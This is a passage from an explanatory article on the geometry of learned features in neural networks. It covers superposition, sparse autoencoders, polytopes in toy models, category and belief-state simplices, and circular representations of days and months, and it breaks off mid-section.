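# The geometry of learned features: polytopes, circles, manifolds and clusters, and whether relations among features are more basic than the features

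## Features, directions and learned dictionaries

The geometry of learned features is the study of how a neural network arranges its internal representations of the properties of its input. It is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes by looking inside it. Most of the work concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds an activation for each token position, which is a vector, or list, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point in a plane, 4,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so researchers speak of directions, distances and shapes in this activation space.

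On the standard account, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each feature of the text at that point. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, mentioning a dog, or probably having a number as its next word. Early evidence for this account came from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and co-workers found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as if adding one fixed vector changed male to female. The pattern is less consistent than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one widely used set of word vectors scored 75% on analogy puzzles of this kind but below 30% on a larger collection.

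The word "feature" is common, but its definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron (a single entry of the activation). They wrote with the third in mind but said they were not strongly attached to it.

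### Overlap in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two entries, and a model represents "mentions a cat" by the direction (1, 0) and "has a happy tone" by (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1. If a text has the cat feature at strength 2 and the happy feature at strength 1, its activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. For the two directions it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The inner product is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees, and negative when the angle is greater. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle and runs from −1 to 1. Both directions here have length 1, so their cosine similarity is also 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

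An inner product is also the simplest way to read a feature off an activation. Reading (2.6, 0.8) along the cat direction gives 2.6, when the true strength is 2. The extra 0.6 is interference from the happy feature, which is its strength of 1 times the overlap of 0.6 between the two directions. Reading along the happy direction gives 2.2 instead of 1, because the cat feature is twice as strong and adds 1.2.

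Now add a third feature, "is in French", at (0, −1). The table of all pairwise inner products is the Gram matrix:

| | cat | happy | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| happy | 0.6 | 1 | −0.8 |
| French | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

Rotating all three arrows together leaves every entry of this table unchanged. Conversely, two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection. Rotation does change how single neurons respond. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each align with one neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron responds to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

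### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Elhage and colleagues split the standard account into two claims. The first is decomposability: one can describe an activation by features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. The second is linearity: each feature *i* has a direction *wᵢ*, and a text with features at strengths *f₁*, *f₂* and so on has the activation

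*x* ≈ *f₁w₁* + *f₂w₂* + *f₃w₃* + …

Together these make up the linear representation hypothesis, which requires only the step from features to activation to be linear. For example, whether a sentence is sarcastic depends on its words in a complicated way, but the hypothesis concerns only how the activation represents the sarcasm. The main argument for the hypothesis is that linear storage is convenient, because most of a network's arithmetic is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

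The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature that a network uses, while the weak version covers only some of them. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, including a circle for the days of the week. They object that nothing could refute the weak version, since its defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. They propose stating each claim for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Linear probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" reached 99% accuracy.

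In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as with the three arrows in the plane above. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features whose directions are not exactly at right angles interfere with each other's readings. Two things limit this interference. Most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so only a few interfere at any one time. Networks also contain nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a text that is happy at strength 1 and has no other features has the activation (0.6, 0.8). Its French reading is −0.8, which the ReLU correctly changes to zero. Its cat reading is 0.6, which should also be zero. Subtracting 0.6 before the ReLU would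 fix this error, but would also lower the cat reading by 0.6 for texts that are about cats.

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, both are present in 0.25%, and a ReLU readout makes errors only on those inputs. The ReLU readout accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best purely linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

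Overlapping directions need not interfere if the model reads a feature with a different vector from the one that stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the probe vector and the representation vector. In the example with only cat and happy, the probe (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the happy direction and returns 2 for cat from (2.6, 0.8), while the probe (0, 1.25) returns 1 for happy. This fails once French is added, because no nonzero vector in the plane is at right angles to both happy and French. For *m* features of which at most *k* are active together, Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to read all of them linearly within a fixed error, and that the width cannot be much smaller. A layer can therefore store a number of features exponential in its width, provided that only a few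 are active at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

The example started from known directions. In a trained language model nobody has the list, and the usual way to estimate one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the basic form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer language model, and up to details of where the biases enter, it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

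*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c* = *c* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + …)

Here *x* is the activation and *f* is the code, with one number for each dictionary entry. The ReLU keeps these numbers from going negative. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the code, which drives most of its numbers to zero, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations of 512 neurons each, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Many later SAEs penalise the number of active entries instead of their total strength. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the open Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries with a target of 80 or 160 active at a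 time.

The columns *d₁*, *d₂*, … of *D* are the decoder vectors. A dictionary feature adds its decoder vector to the reconstructed activation, scaled by the feature's strength. Decoder vectors are in the same space as the activations, so we can compute the cosine similarity of any two and the Gram matrix of a whole dictionary. The encoder also has a vector for each feature, which can differ from the decoder vector. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the decoder vector corresponds to the representation vector and the encoder's row to the probe. This partly resolves the question of which one is the feature's "true" direction.

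Some properties of a dictionary come from design choices. SAEs commonly fix decoder vectors at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the vectors to compensate. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes non-negative codes as a common but inessential choice, which reflects the idea that a component should contribute in only one direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against assuming that an SAE reveals the one true set of features. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so high scores give little reason to trust the geometry of the decoder vectors.

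### Plots and interventions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two or three directions is a linear projection, so a ring in the plot reflects real positions along those directions, but the plot leaves out all the others. The result also depends on the inputs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) obtained smooth curves from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using template sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature or an age. In ordinary mixed text, that quantity would probably account for little of the variation, and the first few directions could miss it.

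UMAP is a nonlinear method that places points on a plane so that near neighbours in the original space tend to stay near neighbours. Bricken and colleagues used it to put the 4,096 features of one dictionary and the 512 of another on a single map. Such a map is useful for finding groups of related features to inspect, but not for measurement, because the groups' sizes, outlines and the gaps between them depend a good deal on the layout procedure.

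Neither kind of plot shows whether the model uses what is plotted, and neither does a successful linear reading. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model forms a representation, which a reading can establish, from whether it uses that representation to produce its output, which requires an intervention to establish.

Steering changes a model's activation, typically by adding a multiple of some direction, to see whether the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers increased the strength of a dictionary feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge. An effect like this shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model relies on it in normal operation, since steering may produce an activation that no text would. Steering along one feature can also change the reading of another, as in the example above, where adding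 one unit of "happy" raises the cat reading by 0.6. A failure to steer is also ambiguous because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, if a feature covers one patch of a curve, pushing along it takes the activation off the curve.

Patching takes its replacement values from a real run. The researcher records the activation for a second input and copies part of it into the run on the first. Lee and colleagues describe a version that rotates both activations, overwrites chosen coordinates of the first with those of the second, and rotates the result back. The patched activation is *Rᵀ*[(*I* − *P*)*Rh₁* + *PRh₂*], where *h₁* and *h₂* are the activations for the first and second inputs, *R* is the rotation and *P* is the projection onto the chosen coordinates. If the output changes as it would have for the second input, then it depends on information in the copied part. However, this doesn't show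 whether the model uses the shape of a feature. Swapping the whole plane that contains a circle works equally well whether or not the model uses the fact that the points lie on a circle. Testing that requires an intervention that moves along the circle, or one that changes the shape and leaves the rest alone.

### What single directions predict about arrangement

Taken strictly, the linear representation hypothesis implies very little about how features are arranged relative to each other. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all representation vectors point in almost the same direction, as do all probe vectors, yet every feature is still read correctly. Accurate reading forces different features towards right angles to each other only when both kinds of vector have lengths near 1.

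The usual expectation about how features are arranged rests on a further assumption, that features occur independently and that overlap between them is harmful and should be kept small. For *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, with *n* greater than *m*, the squared inner products of all ordered pairs add up to at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1.5, which is reached by spacing them evenly at 120 degrees. The directions for cat, happy and French total 2.0. On this view, an overlap of 0.6 between cat and happy is evidence that there were too few dimensions, not that cats have anything to do with happiness. The amount of interference also depends on whether features occur together. The measure in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) is zero for two features that never do, whatever the angle between them.

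That last point weakens the link between how features are arranged and how much they interfere, because which features occur together depends on the world the text describes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard picture assumes uncorrelated features, and that when features are correlated, their overlaps can help reconstruction and produce clusters and cycles. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) goes further, arguing that a list of separate directions loses information contained in their arrangement.

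Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which exists whether or not any model represents it. On this definition, features come first, and their relations in activation space are a by-product of storage. The direction that represents a feature, however, is identified by its relations to the other directions and to the weights that act on it. In layers where no axis is special, as Elhage and colleagues observe of word embeddings, one can transform the whole space and undo the transformation in the weights that follow, which gives an identical model with every direction changed. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If the arrangement of features in circles, curves and clusters carries meaning, a second question is whether the features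 or their relations are more basic.

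## Polytopes in toy models and simplices in language models

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, such as a triangle or a pyramid. In feature geometry, its corners are feature vectors. (The "polytope lens" is a separate idea in interpretability, where polytopes are regions of input space within which a ReLU network computes one linear function.) The best-known feature polytopes come from *Toy Models of Superposition*, for which Elhage and colleagues trained some networks so small that they could plot every feature vector.

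### The toy model

The network receives a list *x* of *n* feature strengths, compresses it to *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then rebuilds the list. Each strength is zero with probability *S*, independently of the others, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance *Iᵢ*, because some features matter more than others to a real task. The whole model is:

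*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*) = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

loss = average over inputs of Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

Column *i* of *W* is the vector *wᵢ* that stores feature *i*, so *h* is a sum of feature vectors scaled by their strengths. The set-up therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis and a known list of features, and training determines only how the vectors are arranged. The model uses the same vectors to store and read the features, so its output depends on *W* only through the Gram matrix, *WᵀW*.

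The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. One option is *W* = [1, 0], which stores feature 1 perfectly and ignores feature 2. The network's best output for feature 2 is then its average, *p*/2, and the expected loss is the variance of feature 2, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

The other option is the antipodal pair, *W* = [1, −1], which stores the features in opposite directions. With zero bias, the two outputs are ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) and ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*). As in Shi and colleagues' version of this case, errors occur only when both features are active. At strengths of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.3. Both features are active with probability *p*², and the expected loss is *p*²/3.

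When each feature is active 5% of the time, the antipodal pair has a loss of 0.0008, against 0.016 for ignoring one feature. The pair has the lower loss as long as *p* is below 4/7. If feature 2 has only a tenth of the importance of feature 1, the threshold drops to 0.16. Without the ReLU, the pair has twice the loss of ignoring one feature at any *p*, even with the best bias.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten such models at each combination of sparsity and importance and found the same sharp boundaries between solutions that the algebra predicts. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

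For larger models, they split the loss by how many features are active at once. When features are sparse, the inputs that matter most have a single active feature. If that feature is at full strength, the interference part of the loss is

Σ *Iⱼ* ReLU(*wⱼ* · *wᵢ* + *bⱼ*)², summed over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*.

A negative inner product between two feature vectors adds nothing to the loss here. A small positive one also adds nothing if the bias is negative enough to cancel it, though the feature vectors must then be longer to make up for the bias. This helps explain why antipodal pairs are common in the results. In *m* dimensions, at most 2*m* nonzero vectors can have no positive inner products with one another, and *m* antipodal pairs at right angles to each other reach that limit.

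A toy model with two dimensions and five features of varying importance stores more of the features as they become sparser. When the features are dense, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon, with some positive interference between neighbours.

### Fractions of a dimension

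To study the shapes more systematically, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity. The number of dimensions per stored feature did not fall smoothly as the features became sparser. It stayed for long stretches at 1 and at 1/2. To see what individual features were doing, they defined the dimensionality of feature *i* as

*Dᵢ* = ‖*wᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ (*ŵᵢ* · *wⱼ*)²

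where *ŵᵢ* is *wᵢ* rescaled to length 1. The sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has *Dᵢ* = 1, and one that shares its direction with others has less. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape. For vectors of length 1, they come out as follows:

| Shape | Corners (*n*) | Dimensions (*m*) | Inner products of one corner with the others | Sum of squares, with its own 1 | *Dᵢ* |
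|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 (twice) | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.333 (three times) | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 (twice), −0.809 (twice) | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.333 (twice), −0.333, 0.138 (twice), −0.805 (twice) | 8/3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one twisted 45 degrees relative to the other. The row above uses the proportions that spread the antiprism's corners evenly.

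In every row, *Dᵢ* equals *m*/*n*. Its numerator is 1, and its denominator is the sum of the squared inner products of all *n* vectors with the direction of vector *i*. If the vectors are spread evenly, this sum is the same for every direction. Over *m* directions at right angles to each other, the sums add up to *n*, because each vector has length 1, so each sum is *n*/*m*.

The fraction alone does not identify the shape. A cube also has eight corners in three dimensions and gives 3/8. An octahedron gives 3/6, or 1/2, the same as an antipodal pair. Elhage and colleagues also looked at which pairs of features had nonzero inner products.

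Most of these shapes appear in the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons on the surface of a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. For eight electrons, the solution is a square antiprism, not a cube. If all the features stored in the toy model have length 1 and equal importance, and the bias is zero, only the interference part of the loss depends on how the features are arranged. Minimising it also means spreading points over a sphere, but the repulsion between them differs from that between electrons.

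Five electrons settle into a triangular bipyramid, which is a triangle around the equator with one point at each pole. In the toy model, the three features in the triangle each have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the two at the poles each have 1/2, whereas an equal split of the three dimensions would give each feature 3/5. The values differ because a bipyramid is a tegum product, a combination of smaller shapes placed in subspaces at right angles to each other. The triangle occupies a plane and the antipodal pair occupies the axis through it, so neither interferes with the other. The dimensionalities still add up to 3. Seven points split similarly into a pentagon of features at 2/5 and a pair at 1/2.

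This also suggests why shapes from ordinary space appear in a model with 30 dimensions, because the large arrangement may be built out of many small ones. Why this should be the best arrangement is less obvious, since confining features to small subspaces leaves less freedom to spread them out. *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) explains it as a trade-off between how many pairs of features interfere and how strongly they do. Neel Nanda gave an example in a comment. If 1,000 vectors spread over all of a 100-dimensional space, almost every pair overlaps slightly. If 500 go into the first 50 dimensions and 500 into the other 50, then 250,000 of the 499,500 pairs don't overlap at all, but the rest overlap more.

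Whether a single large space is better than splitting it into subspaces depends on how steeply the loss rises with overlap. In Jermyn's numerical estimates, the single space is better if the loss rises somewhat faster than the square of the overlap, and splitting is better if it rises more slowly. Larger subspaces work better for very sparse features, because a negative bias removes the effect of small overlaps. The argument makes tegum products plausible but doesn't prove that they are optimal. Nanda pointed out that eight vectors spaced at 45 degrees in a plane include many pairs at right angles with no division into subspaces, and Jermyn agreed that some other arrangement might do better.

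### Unequal and correlated features

The regular shapes depend on the features being equal and independent, which real features are not. Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs that left out the rare feature, because the losses of the two arrangements cross at that point.

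Even in these tiny models, training often failed to find the best arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. In models with many features, the dimensionality of individual features jumped from one fraction to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small drops of this kind, but they only showed such drops in the toy model.

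Correlations between features affect which ones are stored near each other. When two features are always active together, the trained models tend to store them at right angles. If there isn't enough room, the models store them side by side, and with even less room, they store only the sum, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and lose the difference. Features that are never active together tend to be stored in opposite directions, where the interference does no harm.

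In one experiment, the data had two sets of ten features, and all the features in a set were active together. With ten dimensions for the 20 features, each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis. Most of the overlap was between features of different sets, which seldom occurred together. Another experiment used three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. Below a density of about 5%, the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other, which six independent features would not do. As the density rose from 5% to 25%, the pairs merged one after another, and above 50% the solution was close to ordinary PCA.

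So a feature's direction in these models depends on how common the other features are and when they occur, as well as on the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues say they are far from a general theory of these irregular cases.

### Do the regular shapes occur in real models?

Elhage and colleagues themselves thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. None of the experiments described so far found a regular polytope, or a systematic arrangement in antipodal pairs, in a dictionary learned from a real language model. According to Prieto and colleagues, researchers have found circles and clusters of related features in language models, not local regular polytopes. Their own antipodal pairs come from a small autoencoder trained on artificial data.

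There is reason to expect real dictionaries to be different. For instance, a dictionary of 65,536 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers has 16 features per dimension. If the features were spread evenly, each would have a dimensionality of 1/16, far below any fraction in the table. Some features could still form antipodal pairs, which would be easy to look for because their decoder vectors would have a cosine similarity near −1.

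Interpreting such a pair would be harder. An SAE with non-negative codes needs two dictionary features to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative, such as whether a number is above or below average. These features would also point in opposite directions, but they would represent a single variable. Showing the toy model's mechanism at work would require opposite features that are unrelated in meaning and rarely active together, and a later step in the network that removes the negative interference.

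### Simplices for categories

A different kind of polytope claim is about categories of words in trained language models. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) represent a category such as "mammal" by a vector, and a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish by the polytope whose corners are their vectors. They prove that for natural sets of alternatives this polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

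Their argument starts at the end of the network, where a language model has an unembedding vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y*. The probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(*ℓ* · *g*(*y*)), where *ℓ* is the final activation. Suppose adding a vector *v* to *ℓ* makes animal words more likely without favouring any particular animal. Adding *v* multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by exp(*v* · *g*(dog) − *v* · *g*(cat)), so these odds stay the same only if *v* has the same inner product with *g*(dog) and *g*(cat). By the same reasoning, *v* must have the same inner product with the vectors of all animal words, and with a suitable choice of origin, its inner product with the vectors of all other words is zero. The shared value for animal words also fixes a natural length for *v*.

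If the animal vector has the same inner product with every animal word, then it is orthogonal to the difference between any two of them. It is also orthogonal to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors, if these are averages of bird words and mammal words. Park and colleagues prove several results of this type, including that the animal vector is orthogonal to the mammal vector minus the animal vector. Each step down the hierarchy is therefore orthogonal to the vector for the broader category.

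These results depend on a particular way of measuring angles. Park and colleagues whiten the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions across the vocabulary. This doesn't change the model's predictions, as long as the inverse rescaling is applied to the final activations.

They tested the theory on Google's open model Gemma-2B, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and then measured the held-out words against it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. For most noun categories, the held-out members were near 1 and random words near 0.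 When they shuffled the unembedding vectors, the pattern disappeared. The results for Meta's Llama 3 8B were similar.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made the main criticism by rerunning the original code on inputs that should not have produced the result. Five categories of randomly chosen objects formed a simplex just as the animals did. The vectors for joy and sadness were at right angles, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Even a random, untrained unembedding matrix gave the same simplices and right angles for the animal categories.

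Whitening is part of the explanation. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could put all token vectors at exactly right angles to each other. The critics' example uses six tokens in six dimensions, with an invented category that contains the first three tokens and a subcategory that contains only the first. With the lengths that Park and colleagues prescribe, the category vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the subcategory vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The category vector's inner products with itself and with the subcategory vector are both 1/3, so it is at right angles to the difference between the two vectors, as the theorem requires, even though the categories are arbitrary.

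Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. But the cosine similarity of two random directions in *n* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, or about 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. On a plot, angles this close to 90 degrees look the same as a meaningful right angle.

Simplices are even easier to get. Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, any four that are not in a plane form a tetrahedron, and in 2,048 dimensions a few dozen random points will practically always form a simplex. If the vectors to those points also have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other, the simplex will be nearly regular. In the toy models, too, any three vectors in a plane that point in different directions form a triangle, so the findings that needed explaining were that the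 triangles were regular and that the same few fractions kept appearing.

The example of joy and sadness is a weaker objection than it looks. Park and colleagues treat "is a joy word" and "is a sadness word" as separate features. In their theory, words outside a category have an inner product of zero with its vector, so the vectors for joy and sadness should be at right angles. The difference between the two vectors represents the contrast between the emotions. The stronger objection is that the same prediction also holds for nonsense categories.

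The criticism does not undermine the test on held-out words. With 2,048 dimensions, one can usually find a vector that has the same inner product with any few hundred words. But there is no reason to expect that vector to work on other words unless the model represents something the words have in common, and the shuffled version shows that this doesn't happen automatically. So there is good evidence that the unembedding vectors contain information about many WordNet categories, but the simplices and right angles provide very little evidence about how the model organises them.

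*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) looks for the hierarchy in the principal components of word vectors, using balanced parts of WordNet. In both simple word embeddings and large language models, the leading components separate the broad branches and later ones separate finer divisions. This is a more demanding pattern, since there is no reason to expect random vectors to separate broad divisions before narrow ones. It also doesn't require exact right angles between concepts. The original method covers only single-token concepts and the unembedding layer, so it can't test, for example, whether a model represents Babe Ruth as a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by studying the intermediate layers and names that span several tokens.

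### Simplices of beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found a simplex whose corners are not features or categories. Each corner stands for certainty about the hidden state of the process that produces the text, and the points inside stand for degrees of uncertainty. (The residual stream is the running activation to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.)

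They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. One example has three states and emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows these rules but not the starting point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 0. It could be the fixed 0, which has a probability of 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 0, which has a probability of 1/6. The observer now expects a 1 next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second digit is a 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so the observer knows that the third digit will be random.

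In general, if *η* is the row of current probabilities and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of moving between states while emitting token *x*, the new belief is

*η′* = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three such probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can actually occur form a pattern within the triangle, and one can calculate this pattern without looking at the network.

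For a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, the pattern is a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output, then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the final activation, which has 64 numbers. The predictions reproduced the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. The result held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. This shows that a regression from 64 dimensions does not simply reproduce whatever pattern it is fitted to.

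A harder test used a process with 36 possible belief states, several of which give the same prediction for the next token. This also happens in the digit process above. Both digits have a probability of 1/2 at the start, and again when the observer knows that a random digit follows, but the later digits are easier to predict in the second situation. A network that represented only its next prediction would not need to distinguish these beliefs. For the 36-state process, distances between the beliefs recovered from the network closely matched distances between the true beliefs (*R*² = 0.95), and matched differences in the next-token predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The final layer alone did not contain the full pattern, which makes sense because it only has to supply the next prediction. Shai and colleagues recovered the full pattern by combining the activations of all layers.

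The objection to the category simplices is weak here, because chance would not put thousands of points in the right places inside a triangle. But a linear regression can stretch and tilt the pattern it recovers, so the triangle may have different proportions in the activations themselves. Recovering the triangle also doesn't show that the network calculates its predictions from these beliefs. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) counts this work among studies of toy models whose relevance to large language models is unclear. For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states or the probabilities of moving between them, so researchers can't calculate a pattern to compare with the activations.

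## Circles for days of the week and months

The days of the week repeat in a known order, and so do the months. In 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (originally titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*) that language models represent the days in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They also argued that each circle is a single feature that needs two dimensions, and that models use these circles to answer questions about dates.

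### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two features together take up two dimensions, so the claim needs a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that turns some of the inputs into points in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is active on those inputs. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, in one of two ways:

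- The groups are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Such a feature is separable. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The inputs fall into two classes with no points in common, and *b* is always zero in one of them. Such a feature is a mixture. The paper's example is the language of a text, with a separate direction for each language.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift does either. Real data are noisy and rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is

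*S*(*f*) = min *I*(*a*; *b*), over all rotations and all ways to split the coordinates,

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one learns about *b* from knowing *a*:

*I*(*a*; *b*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))]

It is zero if *a* and *b* are independent. The mixture index is

*M*(*f*) = max *P*(|*v* · *f* + *c*| < ε√E[(*v* · *f* + *c*)²]), over all vectors *v* and numbers *c*.

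For a feature in a plane, each choice of *v* and *c* defines a straight line, and the formula gives the share of points in a narrow band around it. The half-width of the band is ε times the points' typical distance from the line, and ε is 0.1 in the paper's ranking of features. An irreducible feature should have a high *S* and a low *M*.

Three simple cases show why it takes two scores:

| Arrangement in the plane | *S* (bits) | *M* | Result |
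|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 | Largely irreducible |
| Four equally common points at the corners of a square | 0 | 0.5 | Separable |
| "French" on one axis and "German" on the other, each active half the time | 1 | just over 0.5 | Mixture |

The best rotation of the seven points lines up three pairs of days, so that both days in each pair have the same horizontal position. The vertical position still identifies the day exactly, and the two coordinates have 1.95 bits of mutual information. No straight line passes through more than two of the points, so *M* is 2/7.

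The corners of the square also lie on a circle, but when the axes are parallel to the sides, each coordinate is an independent choice between two values. If a model placed the four seasons evenly on a circle, they would therefore count as two yes-or-no features under the test. The coordinates for the two languages are not independent, because you can tell from the strength of "French" whether "German" is zero. The languages still fail the test because half of the points lie on a single line.

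The seven points meet the graded test but fail the strict definition, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two-sevenths of the inputs and the rest lie off it. A continuous circle passes both, because any line crosses it in at most two of its infinitely many points. Its *M* is also lower, at about 0.22. So whether the days count as irreducible depends partly on whether the model represents anything between them.

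Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their scores give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility and that the definition concerns statistics rather than what the model does. They considered an alternative based on patching, which looks for the smallest subspace where copying in the contents from another prompt always produces that prompt's answer. They decided against it as the main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted a test that could search a model without one.

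With this definition in hand, they revise the superposition hypothesis. An activation becomes

*x* = *V₁f₁* + *V₂f₂* + *V₃f₃* + …

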